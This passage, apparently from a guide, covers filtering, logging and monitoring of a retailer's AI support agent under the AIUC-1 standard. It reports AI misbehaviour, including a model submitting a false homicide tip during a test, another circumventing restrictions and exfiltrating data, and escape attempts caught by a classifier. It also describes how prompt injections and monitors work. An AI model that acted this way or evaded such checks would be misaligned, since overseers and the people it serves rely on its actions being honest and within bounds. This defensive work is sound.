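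It is unclear whether every certified agent needs an input filter. AIUC does not describe B005 as optional in its July submission, but myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a third-party copy of an earlier version, marks it as optional. A buyer should check the online registry or ask the vendor.

One common fault that AWS lists is checking what users type rigorously but doing little to check tool outputs, retrieved documents, messages between agents and stored memory. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends filtering wherever data crosses from one trust zone to another. For the retailer, that includes filtering attachments and any order field that a customer can fill in, such as the delivery note, because the order lookup passes that text to the model.

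The filter should also inspect exactly what the model will receive, which can differ from what a person sees. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

On the way out, filters inspect the agent's draft before the customer gets it.

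| Requirement | What the filter looks for | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| C003 harmful outputs | Offensive, angry, biased or deceptive text, and risky advice | Instructions for rewiring a broken kettle |
| C004 out-of-scope outputs | Subjects outside the agent's purpose | An opinion on an election |
| C005 agent-specific risks | Categories from the company's own risk taxonomy | A promise of a refund that the policy forbids |
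| C006 security vulnerabilities | Content that could harm the customer's device or account | A link to an unknown site |

C006 needs the least judgement. The retailer can strip any program code from the agent's emails and allow links only to its own website. myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities* marks this requirement as mandatory and describes typical evidence, such as code that encodes risky characters or blocks unsafe links. The other three are harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, calls the safety requirements "incredibly opaque and subjective". A company can reduce this problem by collecting real examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers for each category, which it will need anyway to test the filter.

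Output filters can also make a chat feel slower. Most chatbots display an answer word by word as the model produces it, but FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering* points out that a filter needs the complete answer. The retailer could display the text immediately and remove it if the filter flags it, but the customer may already have read it. It could also stream general answers about delivery times and hold back any answer that contains order data until the filter has checked it. Emails don't have this problem because customers see only the finished message.

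### Personal data, secrets and protected material

Some sensitive data has a recognisable format. A payment card number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a filter can rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the same length. Passwords and access keys often have a known prefix or consist of unusually random characters. AIUC mentions tests for both under A008.

The two leak requirements differ on logs. A006, on personal data, has a core control that covers logs as well as outputs. This matters because a card number that a customer types into the chat ends up in the retailer's log even if the agent never repeats it. Under A008, the core controls cover detecting credentials in users' inputs, keeping them out of generated code and storing them securely. Removing them from logs and conversation histories is supplemental, so a buyer can't assume that a certified agent's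 logs are free of passwords.

Names and addresses have no fixed format, and finding one in a draft isn't necessarily a sign of a leak, because the agent may need to confirm a customer's own delivery address. The retailer can check whose details they are, without relying on judgement, by comparing every address and order number in the draft with the customer's account and blocking those that don't match. The ownership check at the gateway should already stop an order lookup from returning a stranger's details. The comparison is a second barrier for data that arrives by another route, such as the agent's memory of an earlier conversation.

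Trade secrets and copyrighted text are even harder to filter, and the filters for them under A004 and A007 are supplemental. A filter can detect long passages that match documents the company has marked as confidential, but it will miss a paraphrase. If the retailer doesn't want its agent to reveal supplier prices, it should not give the agent access to the price list.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

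A pattern rule searches for fixed words or formats. It runs almost instantly and costs almost nothing, and the reason for each flag is always clear. Rules are the right tool for card numbers and links, but they are weaker against prompt injection, which can be worded in any way.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score. Rai compared several filters on 659 synthetic records, each pairing a user's question with a retrieved text that might contain an attack. Pattern rules caught 68.8% of the attacks, and a widely used classifier from the company ProtectAI caught 88.8%. Rai's own small language model caught 99.4% and flagged 2.6% of the harmless records.

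Rai's most instructive test used 120 pairs of records in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is an ordinary instruction in a disk utility's manual but out of place in a news report. The keyword filter classified both records correctly in 17.5% of pairs, ProtectAI's classifier in 54% and Rai's model in 75%. Rai's model had an advantage because it received the user's question along with the text, while the others received only the text. This is a reason for the retailer to give its filter the conversation so far, not just the latest message.

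A company can also use a second language model as a judge, giving it a policy in plain words and asking whether a draft breaks it. This works for rules with few or no labelled examples, such as "do not promise a refund that the policy forbids", and staff can change a rule by editing a sentence. The disadvantages are delay and cost. *Jev-Guard* (2026) suggests that a slower verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. On 7,033 records, its fast classifier was right 93.72% of the time, compared with 93.36% for a model that generated its verdict as text, and the difference could be chance. The generating model's median delay was 8.81 times as long. The two systems had different prompts and training, so the comparison doesn't show that the design alone caused the difference in speed.

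Published delays vary widely with the set-up. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the same guard model took 14.3 milliseconds in one configuration and 32.75 in another, while a larger model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, took 153. Rai's model took 293 to 404 milliseconds for a single request, well above its 100-millisecond target. As with the gateway's checks, the retailer's customers wouldn't notice any of these delays.

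Cost depends more on the choice of technique. If each of the 10,000 daily conversations contains five messages and five replies, the retailer needs 100,000 checks a day. Rai's model averaged 37 milliseconds per request when it processed requests in batches. At that rate, 100,000 checks would take about an hour on one small machine. Using a large model as judge would add 100,000 model calls a day, which could cost as much as running the agent.

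The sensible arrangement is to run rules and a classifier on everything and keep the judge for borderline scores and emails. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a system that combines rules, a classifier, a restricted language model and a panel of judges. The whole chain finished within 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

### Checking an answer against its sources

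A hallucination is a made-up statement that the model presents as fact. It rarely looks suspicious, so a filter that inspects only the answer will usually miss it. D001's core controls cover factual accuracy and source validation, for example through required citations. A supplemental control covers telling users how confident the system is.

Software usually checks an answer by splitting it into separate claims, finding the passage in the company's records that should support each claim, and testing whether it does. Suppose the agent writes, "Your kettle was delivered on 3 March, and you can return it within 60 days." The delivery date is a field in the order record, so the software can compare the dates directly. The 60 days should come from the returns policy, and a model has to judge whether the policy supports the claim. If the policy allows only 30 days, the software blocks the answer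 or sends it back to the agent with the correct passage.

Many of a support agent's factual claims concern dates, amounts and order statuses, which ordinary code can verify. The retailer should check those by code and use a model only for statements about policy. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), a post by a company that sells such checks, describes hallucination detection as almost entirely a matter for a model's judgement, which is too pessimistic for a support agent.

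Both methods depend on the source. If the returns page is out of date, the check will approve an answer that repeats its mistake. It can also approve an answer that contains only true sentences but leaves out an important exception. A filter for prompt injection won't help with false source material either. Rai tried the model on PoisonedRAG, a public dataset in which attackers plant fluent but false facts in the documents an AI system consults. It caught almost nothing, because those texts contain no instructions to detect. The retailer therefore has to control who can edit its policy pages.

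### Thresholds and false alarms

A classifier gives each text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system treats the text as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also annoys more honest customers by wrongly flagging their messages. The following figures are invented but show a typical pattern. They assume that 50 of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations contain an injection attempt.

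| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Missed attacks a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 1 | about 498 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 5 | about 100 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% | 15 | about 10 |

At the middle setting, the filter catches 45 of the 50 attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950 conversations, which is about 100. It therefore raises about 145 alerts a day, of which 45, or 31%, are real. In general:

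share of alerts that are real = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + harmless conversations flagged)

This share depends heavily on how common attacks are. With only 5 attempts a day, the same filter catches 4 or 5 of them and still raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of the alerts a reviewer opens are real, even though the filter is no worse than before.

A company rarely knows its attack rate beforehand, and the rate may be very low. In the web survey that Rai cites, roughly one address in 100,000 had a confirmed injection. Attackers have more to gain from messages to an agent that pays refunds than from the average web page, but a retailer that plans for 50 attempts a day could easily get five.

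False-alarm rates measured for existing products give an idea of the workload. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested four systems on harmless prompts as part of a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The last three columns below apply the false-alarm rates from that test to the retailer, generously assuming that each system catches 90% of injection attempts.

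| System | Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms a day | Real alerts with 50 attempts | Real alerts with 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | about 10 | 82% | 31% |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% | about 60 | 43% | 7% |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% | about 159 | 22% | 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | about 219 | 17% | 2% |

Even these figures may be too favourable, because such tests count single texts and a conversation contains several. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 4.9% of five-message conversations, or nearly 490 conversations a day. But the errors cluster, since a customer with an unusual way of writing will set the filter off repeatedly, so the true number is probably between 100 and 490. Adding filters also increases false alarms. *GuardrailAgent* counts an attack as detected if the system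 flags either the prompt or the response, which raises the detection rate but means that an honest customer can be wrongly flagged at either point.

The same arithmetic applies to hallucination checks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers contain invented information. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers will raise 160 correct alerts and 490 false ones. The real rates depend on how clearly the retailer's policy is written and on what the retailer counts as invented, so it has to measure them itself by having staff label several hundred answers.

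Some companies set the threshold according to the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. The transport system's limit was 3%, and at the chosen threshold of 0.42 its classifier flagged 2.7% of harmless texts and missed 2.0% of dangerous ones. For the retailer, a 2.7% rate would mean about 269 false alarms a day. That is far too many if each one blocks a customer, but it may be acceptable if the consequence is mild. The retailer could set two thresholds, blocking messages that score above the higher one and continuing the conversation without the refund tool when a score falls between them. An honest customer in the middle range would still get an answer about the kettle and would just have to wait for a person to issue the refund.

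### How accurate guardrails are in tests

A guardrail's false-positive rate can vary widely between studies. PromptGuard flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent*, but Rai found that Prompt-Guard-86M, a Meta model with the same name, flagged 69% of harmless records. The versions may differ, but the test material probably matters more. Rai's harmless records included documentation full of ordinary instructions, which the model misclassified as attacks. At a 69% rate, it would flag nearly 6,900 of the retailer's harmless conversations every day.

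Google's family of guard models, ShieldGemma, shows a similar contrast. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), it raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injection attempts. In *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning and responses, the ShieldGemma models blocked a lot of safe content.

The guard models also flagged more of NotInject's harmless prompts when those prompts contained more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* grouped the prompts by how many such words they contained, with 113 prompts in each group. Granite flagged 2 of the prompts with one suspicious word (1.8%) and 12 of those with three (10.6%). WildGuard's count rose from 1 to 3, and Qwen3Guard's from 0 to 4. A customer with an honest complaint may use several suspicious words, as in "ignore my previous message, the system charged me twice".

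Detection rates can also vary by language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its model missed only 4 of 4,417 injection attempts in Russian but 12% of those in English. A retailer that serves customers in several languages needs a separate figure for each. The injection test sets contained only attacks, and the paper rightly warns that its detection rates mean little without the rate of over-blocking, because a filter that blocks everything would also catch every attack.

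Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector across datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Detectors based on transformers, the design behind modern language models, were strongest overall, but a simple word-count model remained competitive on a test with difficult harmless examples. They argue that buyers should compare detectors at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, because a detector can rank attacks above harmless messages on average and still miss many attacks at the strict threshold a business needs.

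Small tests can also make a filter look better than it is. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), no model with at least four billion parameters raised a false alarm on 125 harmless prompts. But the 95% confidence interval for each model's false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 2.9%, and the upper end would mean about 289 false alarms a day for the retailer. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%, the retailer would need about 370 harmless messages without a false alarm, or about 3,700 for a rate below 0.1%. It handles 10,000 conversations a day, so it can collect enough harmless messages in an afternoon, although someone has to confirm that they are harmless.

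Attackers who adapt to a particular filter get past it more often than any of these detection rates suggest.

### Checks on generated code

B010 applies to agents that write code. Its core controls cover safe handling of web inputs and database queries, proper login and permission checks, and trustworthy software packages. These controls are needed, since code from more than 100 models passed security tests only 56% of the time on average in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a study by a company that sells code security tools.

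A guard model is a poor substitute for established tools that scan code for security flaws. *Jev-Guard* reports 96.86% accuracy on single functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of real security flaws, but only 50%, no better than chance, on pairs of a flawed function and its corrected version. The score on single functions is probably high because most code in such a collection is safe.

### Why filters cannot replace limits on actions

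A filter that catches 90% of 50 daily attempts lets through five a day, or about 1,800 a year. The gateway's refund cap and hourly limit restrict the losses from those five. Without them, a single successful attempt could cost as much as the payment account allows.

The limits also apply to refunds for false claims and misread order numbers, which give a filter no suspicious text to find.

If the budget allows only the limits or the output filter at first, an agent that can move money should get the limits. An agent that only answers questions should get the output filter, because it has little to limit.

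### Signs of a badly set filter

Blocked customers are the most visible sign that a filter is too strict, but the retailer may not hear about the problem because they may phone instead or shop elsewhere. Staff can read a random sample of blocked messages each week and count how many were harmless. They can also check whether blocked customers contact the company again by another route. Telling customers that a filter has blocked their message, a supplemental control under B005, gives them a reason to rephrase it or ask for a person.

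It takes longer to notice that reviewers are ignoring alerts. If 96% of alerts are false, reviewers learn that closing an alert is nearly always correct, and they will soon close the real ones too. Typical signs are a growing queue or alerts closed within seconds. At two minutes each, 145 alerts a day would take almost five hours to review, so a team that clears them in 20 minutes isn't reading them. The remedy is a higher threshold or a milder automatic response, because any improvement from asking reviewers to concentrate harder won't last.

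A lack of alerts can be the most dangerous sign because it is easily mistaken for good news. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% should raise about 100 alerts a day even if nobody attacks, so a day without alerts almost certainly means that something has broken. An update may have disconnected the filter, customers' attachments may now bypass it, or it may be timing out and letting everything through. The retailer can send a harmless test message every hour that the filter should always flag, and raise an alarm if it gets through. It should also decide what happens when the filter doesn't respond. Continuing the conversation without the refund and email tools is safer than continuing as normal, and less disruptive than closing the chat.

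Filters also gradually become less effective. AWS warns against configuring them only once, and against logging their decisions with too little context to detect the decline. A useful record includes the score, the threshold, the filter version, the source of the text and what the system did with it. With those details, an engineer can see whether a rise in alerts followed a change in the filter or a change in what customers write.

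AIUC-1 only partly covers this upkeep. According to myctrl.tools, the typical evidence for B005's core control is a screenshot of the filter's configuration, while a report on its false positives, missed cases and delay belongs to a supplemental control. An agent can therefore meet B005 with a filter whose error rates nobody has measured. B002's quarterly reviews and the outside tests should expose a filter that misses obvious attacks, but they may not reveal one that blocks honest customers. A buyer should ask the vendor for the filter's rates of false positives and missed cases, how many messages each rate is based on, and when they were last measured.

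## Monitoring behaviour in production

A refund can pass the gateway and every filter and still be wrong. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived late, and the agent misreads this as a report of damage and refunds the full $60. The money goes to the right card, the amount is within the limit, and the customer has little reason to complain. The retailer will find such mistakes only if it records the agent's actions and has people or software check the records.

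### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 obliges a company to keep records and raise certain alerts, but regular checks of the agent's ordinary work are optional.

| Control | What it covers | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Logging inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Core |
| E015.3 | Storing logs with retention periods, access controls and data sanitation | Core |
| D003.3 | Tracking all tool calls and watching for unauthorised access attempts | Core |
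| B006.2 | Alerts when the agent acts outside its bounds | Core |
| E009 | Logging third parties' connections, sessions and access to data | Core, but alerts on unusual access are supplemental |
| C008 | Ongoing monitoring of outputs by risk category | Applies only if the company selects it |
| C007 | Flagging high-risk outputs for human review | Optional |

An earlier release similarly treated logging and review differently. It made logging model activity (E015) mandatory and flagging high-risk outputs (C007) optional, according to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* and *Flag high risk outputs*. Even a company that selects C007 need not show that anyone reads the flagged outputs, because the core controls cover only defining high-risk outputs and detecting them automatically. Assigning reviewers and tracking their response times are supplemental.

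The compulsory alerts mostly concern boundaries. They should go off if the retailer's agent tries to reach the payroll system, but the agent is allowed to refund a $60 kettle, so the mistaken refund triggers no alert. The agent could repeat that mistake every day, with each instance in a complete log, and still conform to AIUC-1. Other core controls narrow this gap only a little. C005, for example, covers logging violations of the company's own risk categories, but only the violations that a detector catches are logged. The quarterly outside tests show how the agent handles the testers' cases, which may differ from how it handles customers' cases.

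AIUC recommends more than its core controls require. It told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that monitoring should evaluate "the sequence and consequences of actions as well as final outputs". The FSB's final guidance of 15 October 2026 calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank that buys a certified agent should therefore ask whether the vendor selected C007 and C008, who reviews the agent's work, and how many conversations the reviewers checked last month.

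### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly selected web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, after 81. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the tip had been in the website's records all along, marked as spam, but the police learned of it only from Anthropic.

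Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this kind of case as minimal. Because the tip came from a test, the case does not indicate how often customers' agents misbehave. It shows that even a leading AI developer can take ten weeks to notice something its own system did.

If a fault in the retailer's agent went unnoticed for 72 days, the earlier formula would give a maximum loss of $100 × 20 × 24 × 72 = $3,456,000. The likely loss is far smaller. If 1 conversation in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund of $60, the retailer pays 10 wrong refunds a day and loses $43,200 over the 72 days. Those refunds all fall within the gateway's limits, so only monitoring can detect the fault sooner.

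### A record of one refund

The table shows a possible execution record for the late kettle. "Fingerprint" here means a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if the text changes.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and step | Conversation 83120, step 7, after step 6 | Puts the agent's actions in order |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Matches the record to the payment system's |
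| Agent | The support agent's own service account | Separates its actions from employees' |
| Customer | Code c-5f19, from the login session | Links a customer's refunds without a name |
| Versions | Model version, prompt 41, refund policy 12 | Shows whether errors began with a change |
| Input | Location and fingerprint of the message "my kettle came four days late" | Leads a reviewer to the customer's words |
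| Retrieved data | Order 7741, $60 paid by card, delivered 30 November | Shows which facts the agent had |
| Tool call | Issue refund: order 7741, $60, reason "damaged" | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Gateway decision | Allowed: customer owns the order, ninth refund this hour | Shows which checks ran |
| Approval | None needed below $100 | Names the approver of a larger refund |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference R-2209 | Confirms that money moved |
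| Later events | None | Leaves room for a complaint or reversal |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of step 6 | Reveals alterations |

A reviewer who sees the reason "damaged" next to a message about lateness can spot the mistake in seconds, but would see nothing wrong in a log of the tool call alone.

Most of these fields follow AIUC's list for the FSB, which includes retrieved content, the identities and permissions used, the outcome of policy checks, and the consequences of each action. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has a shorter list: the exact input, its date and time, the user account, where the request came from, the exact output and the model version. HITRUST's list is enough for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent's model output shows only that it requested a refund, so the retailer also needs the gateway's decision and the payment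 system's reply.

The gateway should write the record because the actual call and result pass through it. If the agent kept its own log and misread the customer's message, it could repeat the error in the evidence.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

The sample record has no field for the model's reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. Whether to log this text is disputed. In June 2026, the FSB sought comments on draft practices for financial institutions (FSB, 2026). According to AIUC's response, the draft favoured reasoning logs in three places: it listed them as enhanced documentation for generative AI, described ways to trace an agent's full reasoning path, and suggested monitoring that records the reasoning at each autonomous decision.

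Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* argues that if a company logs an agent's tool calls but not its reasoning, an investigator can't reconstruct why the agent used a sensitive tool. Pillar sells AI security products, but its point is sound. The record of the kettle refund shows that the agent chose the wrong reason code, but not whether it misread the message or confused two customers' complaints.

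AIUC objects that the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its decision, and notes that the FSB concedes this in an annex to its draft. A fluent explanation can therefore give an investigator false confidence. Storing the displayed reasoning also creates risks to privacy, security, legal privilege and trade secrets. AIUC prefers execution records because the company can verify them, and would treat summaries of the model's reasoning as unverified supplements.

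The reasoning explains even less when several agents work in a chain. Ramasamy, another respondent to the consultation, points out that each agent's text covers only its own part. If one agent classifies the complaint and a second issues the refund, the second may give a sensible reason for acting on the first one's mistake.

AIUC-1 lists "reasoning traces where available" in E015, within the supplemental control on full execution chains. In its submission, AIUC also accepts reasoning as a supplement but warns that it is unverified. The control's text omits this warning, so a company that follows the standard alone might give these traces too much weight.

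AIUC has the better argument about evidence, but reasoning logs are still useful for detecting problems. If the agent writes "the customer isn't entitled to this, but a refund will end the chat", someone should review the refund, whether or not that reasoning actually caused it. Reassuring text deserves much less weight and shouldn't close an investigation. Logs are most useful when they contradict the execution record. For example, if the reasoning mentions a photo of a cracked kettle but the record shows no attachment, the reviewer has found an error that neither source would have revealed alone.

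The retailer should build its execution records first. It can then label the reasoning as unverified and keep it in a separate store for a short period. A bank should check the FSB's final text, which replaced the June draft, before deciding. CNA reports that, among other changes, the final text replaces advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" with a warning that they "do not reason like humans".

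### Joining, protecting and keeping the records

One request produces several records, such as the customer's message, the order lookup, the refund and the confirmation email. The gateway gives them all the same conversation number, and each one includes a reference to the step before it. Together they form a trace that a reviewer can read from beginning to end. The retailer should also pass the conversation number to the payment system, so that staff investigating a disputed payment can find the conversation that led to it.

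IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, argues that existing audit systems often capture isolated events, and that auditing an agent requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. In the kettle's trace, the customer's message shows the intent, the gateway's decision shows the authorisation, and the payment reference shows the execution. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's records also need to name the first agent and the permissions that came with the task.

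A trace is only useful if it is complete, so the retailer can compare the payment system's list of refunds with the gateway's records every night. A refund without a record means that something bypassed the gateway or that logging failed, and either is serious.

Someone who has made or concealed a mistake may want to tamper with the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which each record contains the fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes step 6 from $600 to $60, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in step 7. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, but the technique is old and simple.

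A person with full control of the log could change step 6 and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent records, without causing a mismatch in the chain. The retailer can guard against both by copying the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a system that the log's administrators can't change, or by using storage that prevents changes and deletions. The chain also can't show that a record was correct to begin with. Tamper-evident logs are supplemental under AIUC-1, so a buyer should ask about them.

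**Personal data.** HITRUST's list calls for the exact input and output, while Sharif's format excludes raw personal data and stores only fingerprints of the input and output. Full transcripts fill the log with addresses and complaints. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a text someone still has matches the original, so a reviewer could not learn from it that the customer had complained about lateness.

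The retailer can avoid this choice by using two databases. The first holds the execution records, which contain customer codes, amounts, decisions and a fingerprint of each transcript. The second, open to fewer people, holds the transcripts themselves after software has removed card numbers and passwords. Deleting a transcript leaves the chain of records intact because the chain contains only the transcript's fingerprint. Short values such as phone numbers need random codes instead of fingerprints, because a computer can try every possible number until it finds the one that matches.

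AIUC-1 calls for "appropriate retention periods" for logs without giving a number. The draft standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, also leaves room for judgement, since it balances the depth of logging against privacy and performance. The Philadelphia case suggests that 30 days is too short, because a company with that limit would have deleted the relevant records six weeks before it discovered the problem.

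Execution records are cheap enough to keep for longer. If each of the 10,000 daily conversations produces 12 records of two kilobytes, a year's records take up about 88 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The retailer might keep them for at least a year, or longer if customers can dispute a payment after that. It might keep transcripts for perhaps 90 days, unless a conversation is under investigation.

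### Fixed rules and unusual patterns

The fastest kind of monitoring applies fixed rules to each record as it arrives. The retailer should raise an alert if the agent calls a function that isn't on its list, if it tries to reach an unapproved server, or if anyone uses its credentials outside the gateway. None of these should happen in normal operation, so false alarms will be rare and staff can take every alert seriously.

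The retailer should also count the calls the gateway blocks. AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could reasonably have caused an incident but did not, for example because a control worked. A single blocked refund of $150 is probably a misjudgement by the model, but 30 in an hour suggest an attack or a faulty prompt. Staff who look only at refunds that went through will miss this warning.

E009 extends the records to third parties, such as a contractor who maintains the order system. Its optional alerts cover repeated failed logins, unexpected numbers of calls, and credentials used outside their approved scope. These alerts are worth adding because a contractor's account may have access that the agent lacks.

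Anomaly detection compares current activity with normal activity. Suppose the agent issues 200 refunds a day, or about 8.3 an hour. If refunds arrive independently and at the same average rate all day, an hour with 17 or more will occur by chance about once every eight days. An alert at 17 would therefore cause few false alarms and would warn staff before the agent reached its limit of 20. A real retailer would need different alert levels for different hours and seasons, because refunds rise at predictable times such as January.

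Such an alert catches a sudden surge in refunds but misses a small, steady number of wrong ones. Ten wrong refunds a day add less than one refund every two hours, which is too few to stand out from normal variation. A person or an automated system has to read the conversations to find them.

### Reviewing whole conversations with a model

Reading 10,000 conversations a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours, the daily work of more than 40 full-time employees. According to MSP Advisory's response to the FSB, the June draft conceded that real-time human monitoring of agents does not scale, and that detecting some problems may require another AI agent. MSP Advisory objected that the draft recognised the risks of agents but relied on weak tools to govern them.

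For the retailer, a second model could receive each trace after the conversation ends, along with the returns policy and a few specific questions. Did the customer ask for the refund? Does the stated reason match the message? Does the email match what the payment system did? The model cites the step number that supports each answer, so that a person can check it quickly.

This kind of review can reveal problems that don't appear in any single step. One refund for a damaged item is ordinary, but six in a month to the same customer may be fraud, even if the agent handled each claim correctly. The reviewing model can detect this only if the records link the customer's conversations.

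Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar search of about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations, training environments and logs from agents working under other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

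An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic identified that set only in August, at least six months after the January incident. A better reviewing model would not have helped, because it would never have received those transcripts. The retailer should therefore check every day that the number of conversations reviewed matches the number that took place.

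The number of false alarms depends heavily on what the model reviews. Suppose it catches 8 of the day's 10 wrong refunds and wrongly flags 5% of everything else it reviews.

| Conversations reviewed | Wrong refunds caught | False alarms | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 8 | about 500 | about 17 hours |
| The 200 with a refund | 8 | about 10 | about 36 minutes |

The retailer should start with the 200. It can add other groups later, such as conversations in which the agent refused a refund.

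Software can also review an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Review beforehand is worthwhile for actions that no one can undo. For a $60 refund, a review within the hour is usually soon enough, and it can also consider what happened after the refund.

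A reviewing model can miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer, and it reads text written by customers who may try to influence it. It should have no tools, and people should regularly check its verdicts.

### Random samples

Staff should read some conversations chosen purely at random, including ones that triggered no alert. Otherwise the retailer learns only about the kinds of mistake its monitors already detect. The chance that a sample contains at least one mistake is:

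chance of finding a mistake = 1 − (1 − share of conversations with a mistake)^(number reviewed)

If 1 conversation in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund, a reviewer who reads 500 conversations has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2,995 conversations, which takes 100 hours at about two minutes each.

Sampling only conversations that contain a refund is far more efficient than sampling all conversations at random. The 10 daily mistakes are all among the 200 refunds, so 1 refund in 20 is wrong, and checking 59 refunds gives a 95% chance of finding a mistake. That takes about two hours. An employee who checked 10 refunds a day would probably find a mistake within a week. Checking 10 random conversations a day would take about 300 days to give the same chance.

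The smaller sample leaves out customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused, and they are the ones it has treated worst. The retailer should therefore draw a second sample from refused requests, and keep a small general sample to catch problems nobody anticipated.

If staff review 500 random conversations and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which could still mean 60 wrong refunds a day. Finding three mistakes in 3,000 conversations doesn't give a precise rate either, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they read. If they notice only half, they need to read twice as many conversations to reach the same confidence.

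Random samples rarely catch very rare behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from the company's offline monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. At a rate of 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, a reviewer would need to read about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The retailer can't assume that these rates apply to its own agent, because they come from another model doing other work and include only what the monitoring detected. But they show why the most serious actions need fixed rules and automatic review of every record.

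### Drift after a change

An agent's behaviour can drift, or change over time, suddenly or gradually. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning, in its final report, that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially with new tools or prompts. Even a small edit can be enough. For example, if someone tries to shorten chats by adding "resolve complaints quickly" to the retailer's prompt, the agent may start to offer refunds sooner.

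The version field in each record lets the retailer compare behaviour before and after a change. The retailer can send 10% of conversations to the new version and compare the two versions by the share of conversations that end in a refund, the number of blocked calls, and how often customers ask for a person. In one day the new version would handle 1,000 conversations and should issue about 20 refunds. If it issued 40, the retailer would know within a day that something had changed.

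A rise in wrong refunds is much harder to detect. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000 conversations, staff would have to check roughly 9,000 conversations for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they checked only conversations with refunds, they would need about 180. The new version issues about 20 refunds a day, so the comparison would take nine days. The retailer can wait that long, send more customers to the new version, or rely partly on tests before release.

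E004 requires an accountable person to approve important changes, such as a 10% shift in test performance. That threshold is too coarse to catch an increase in rare, harmful errors. If wrong refunds doubled, the share of conversations without one would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The retailer should therefore set separate thresholds for its most serious risks.

Behaviour can also change without announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first, and the company identified them only after many users reported problems.

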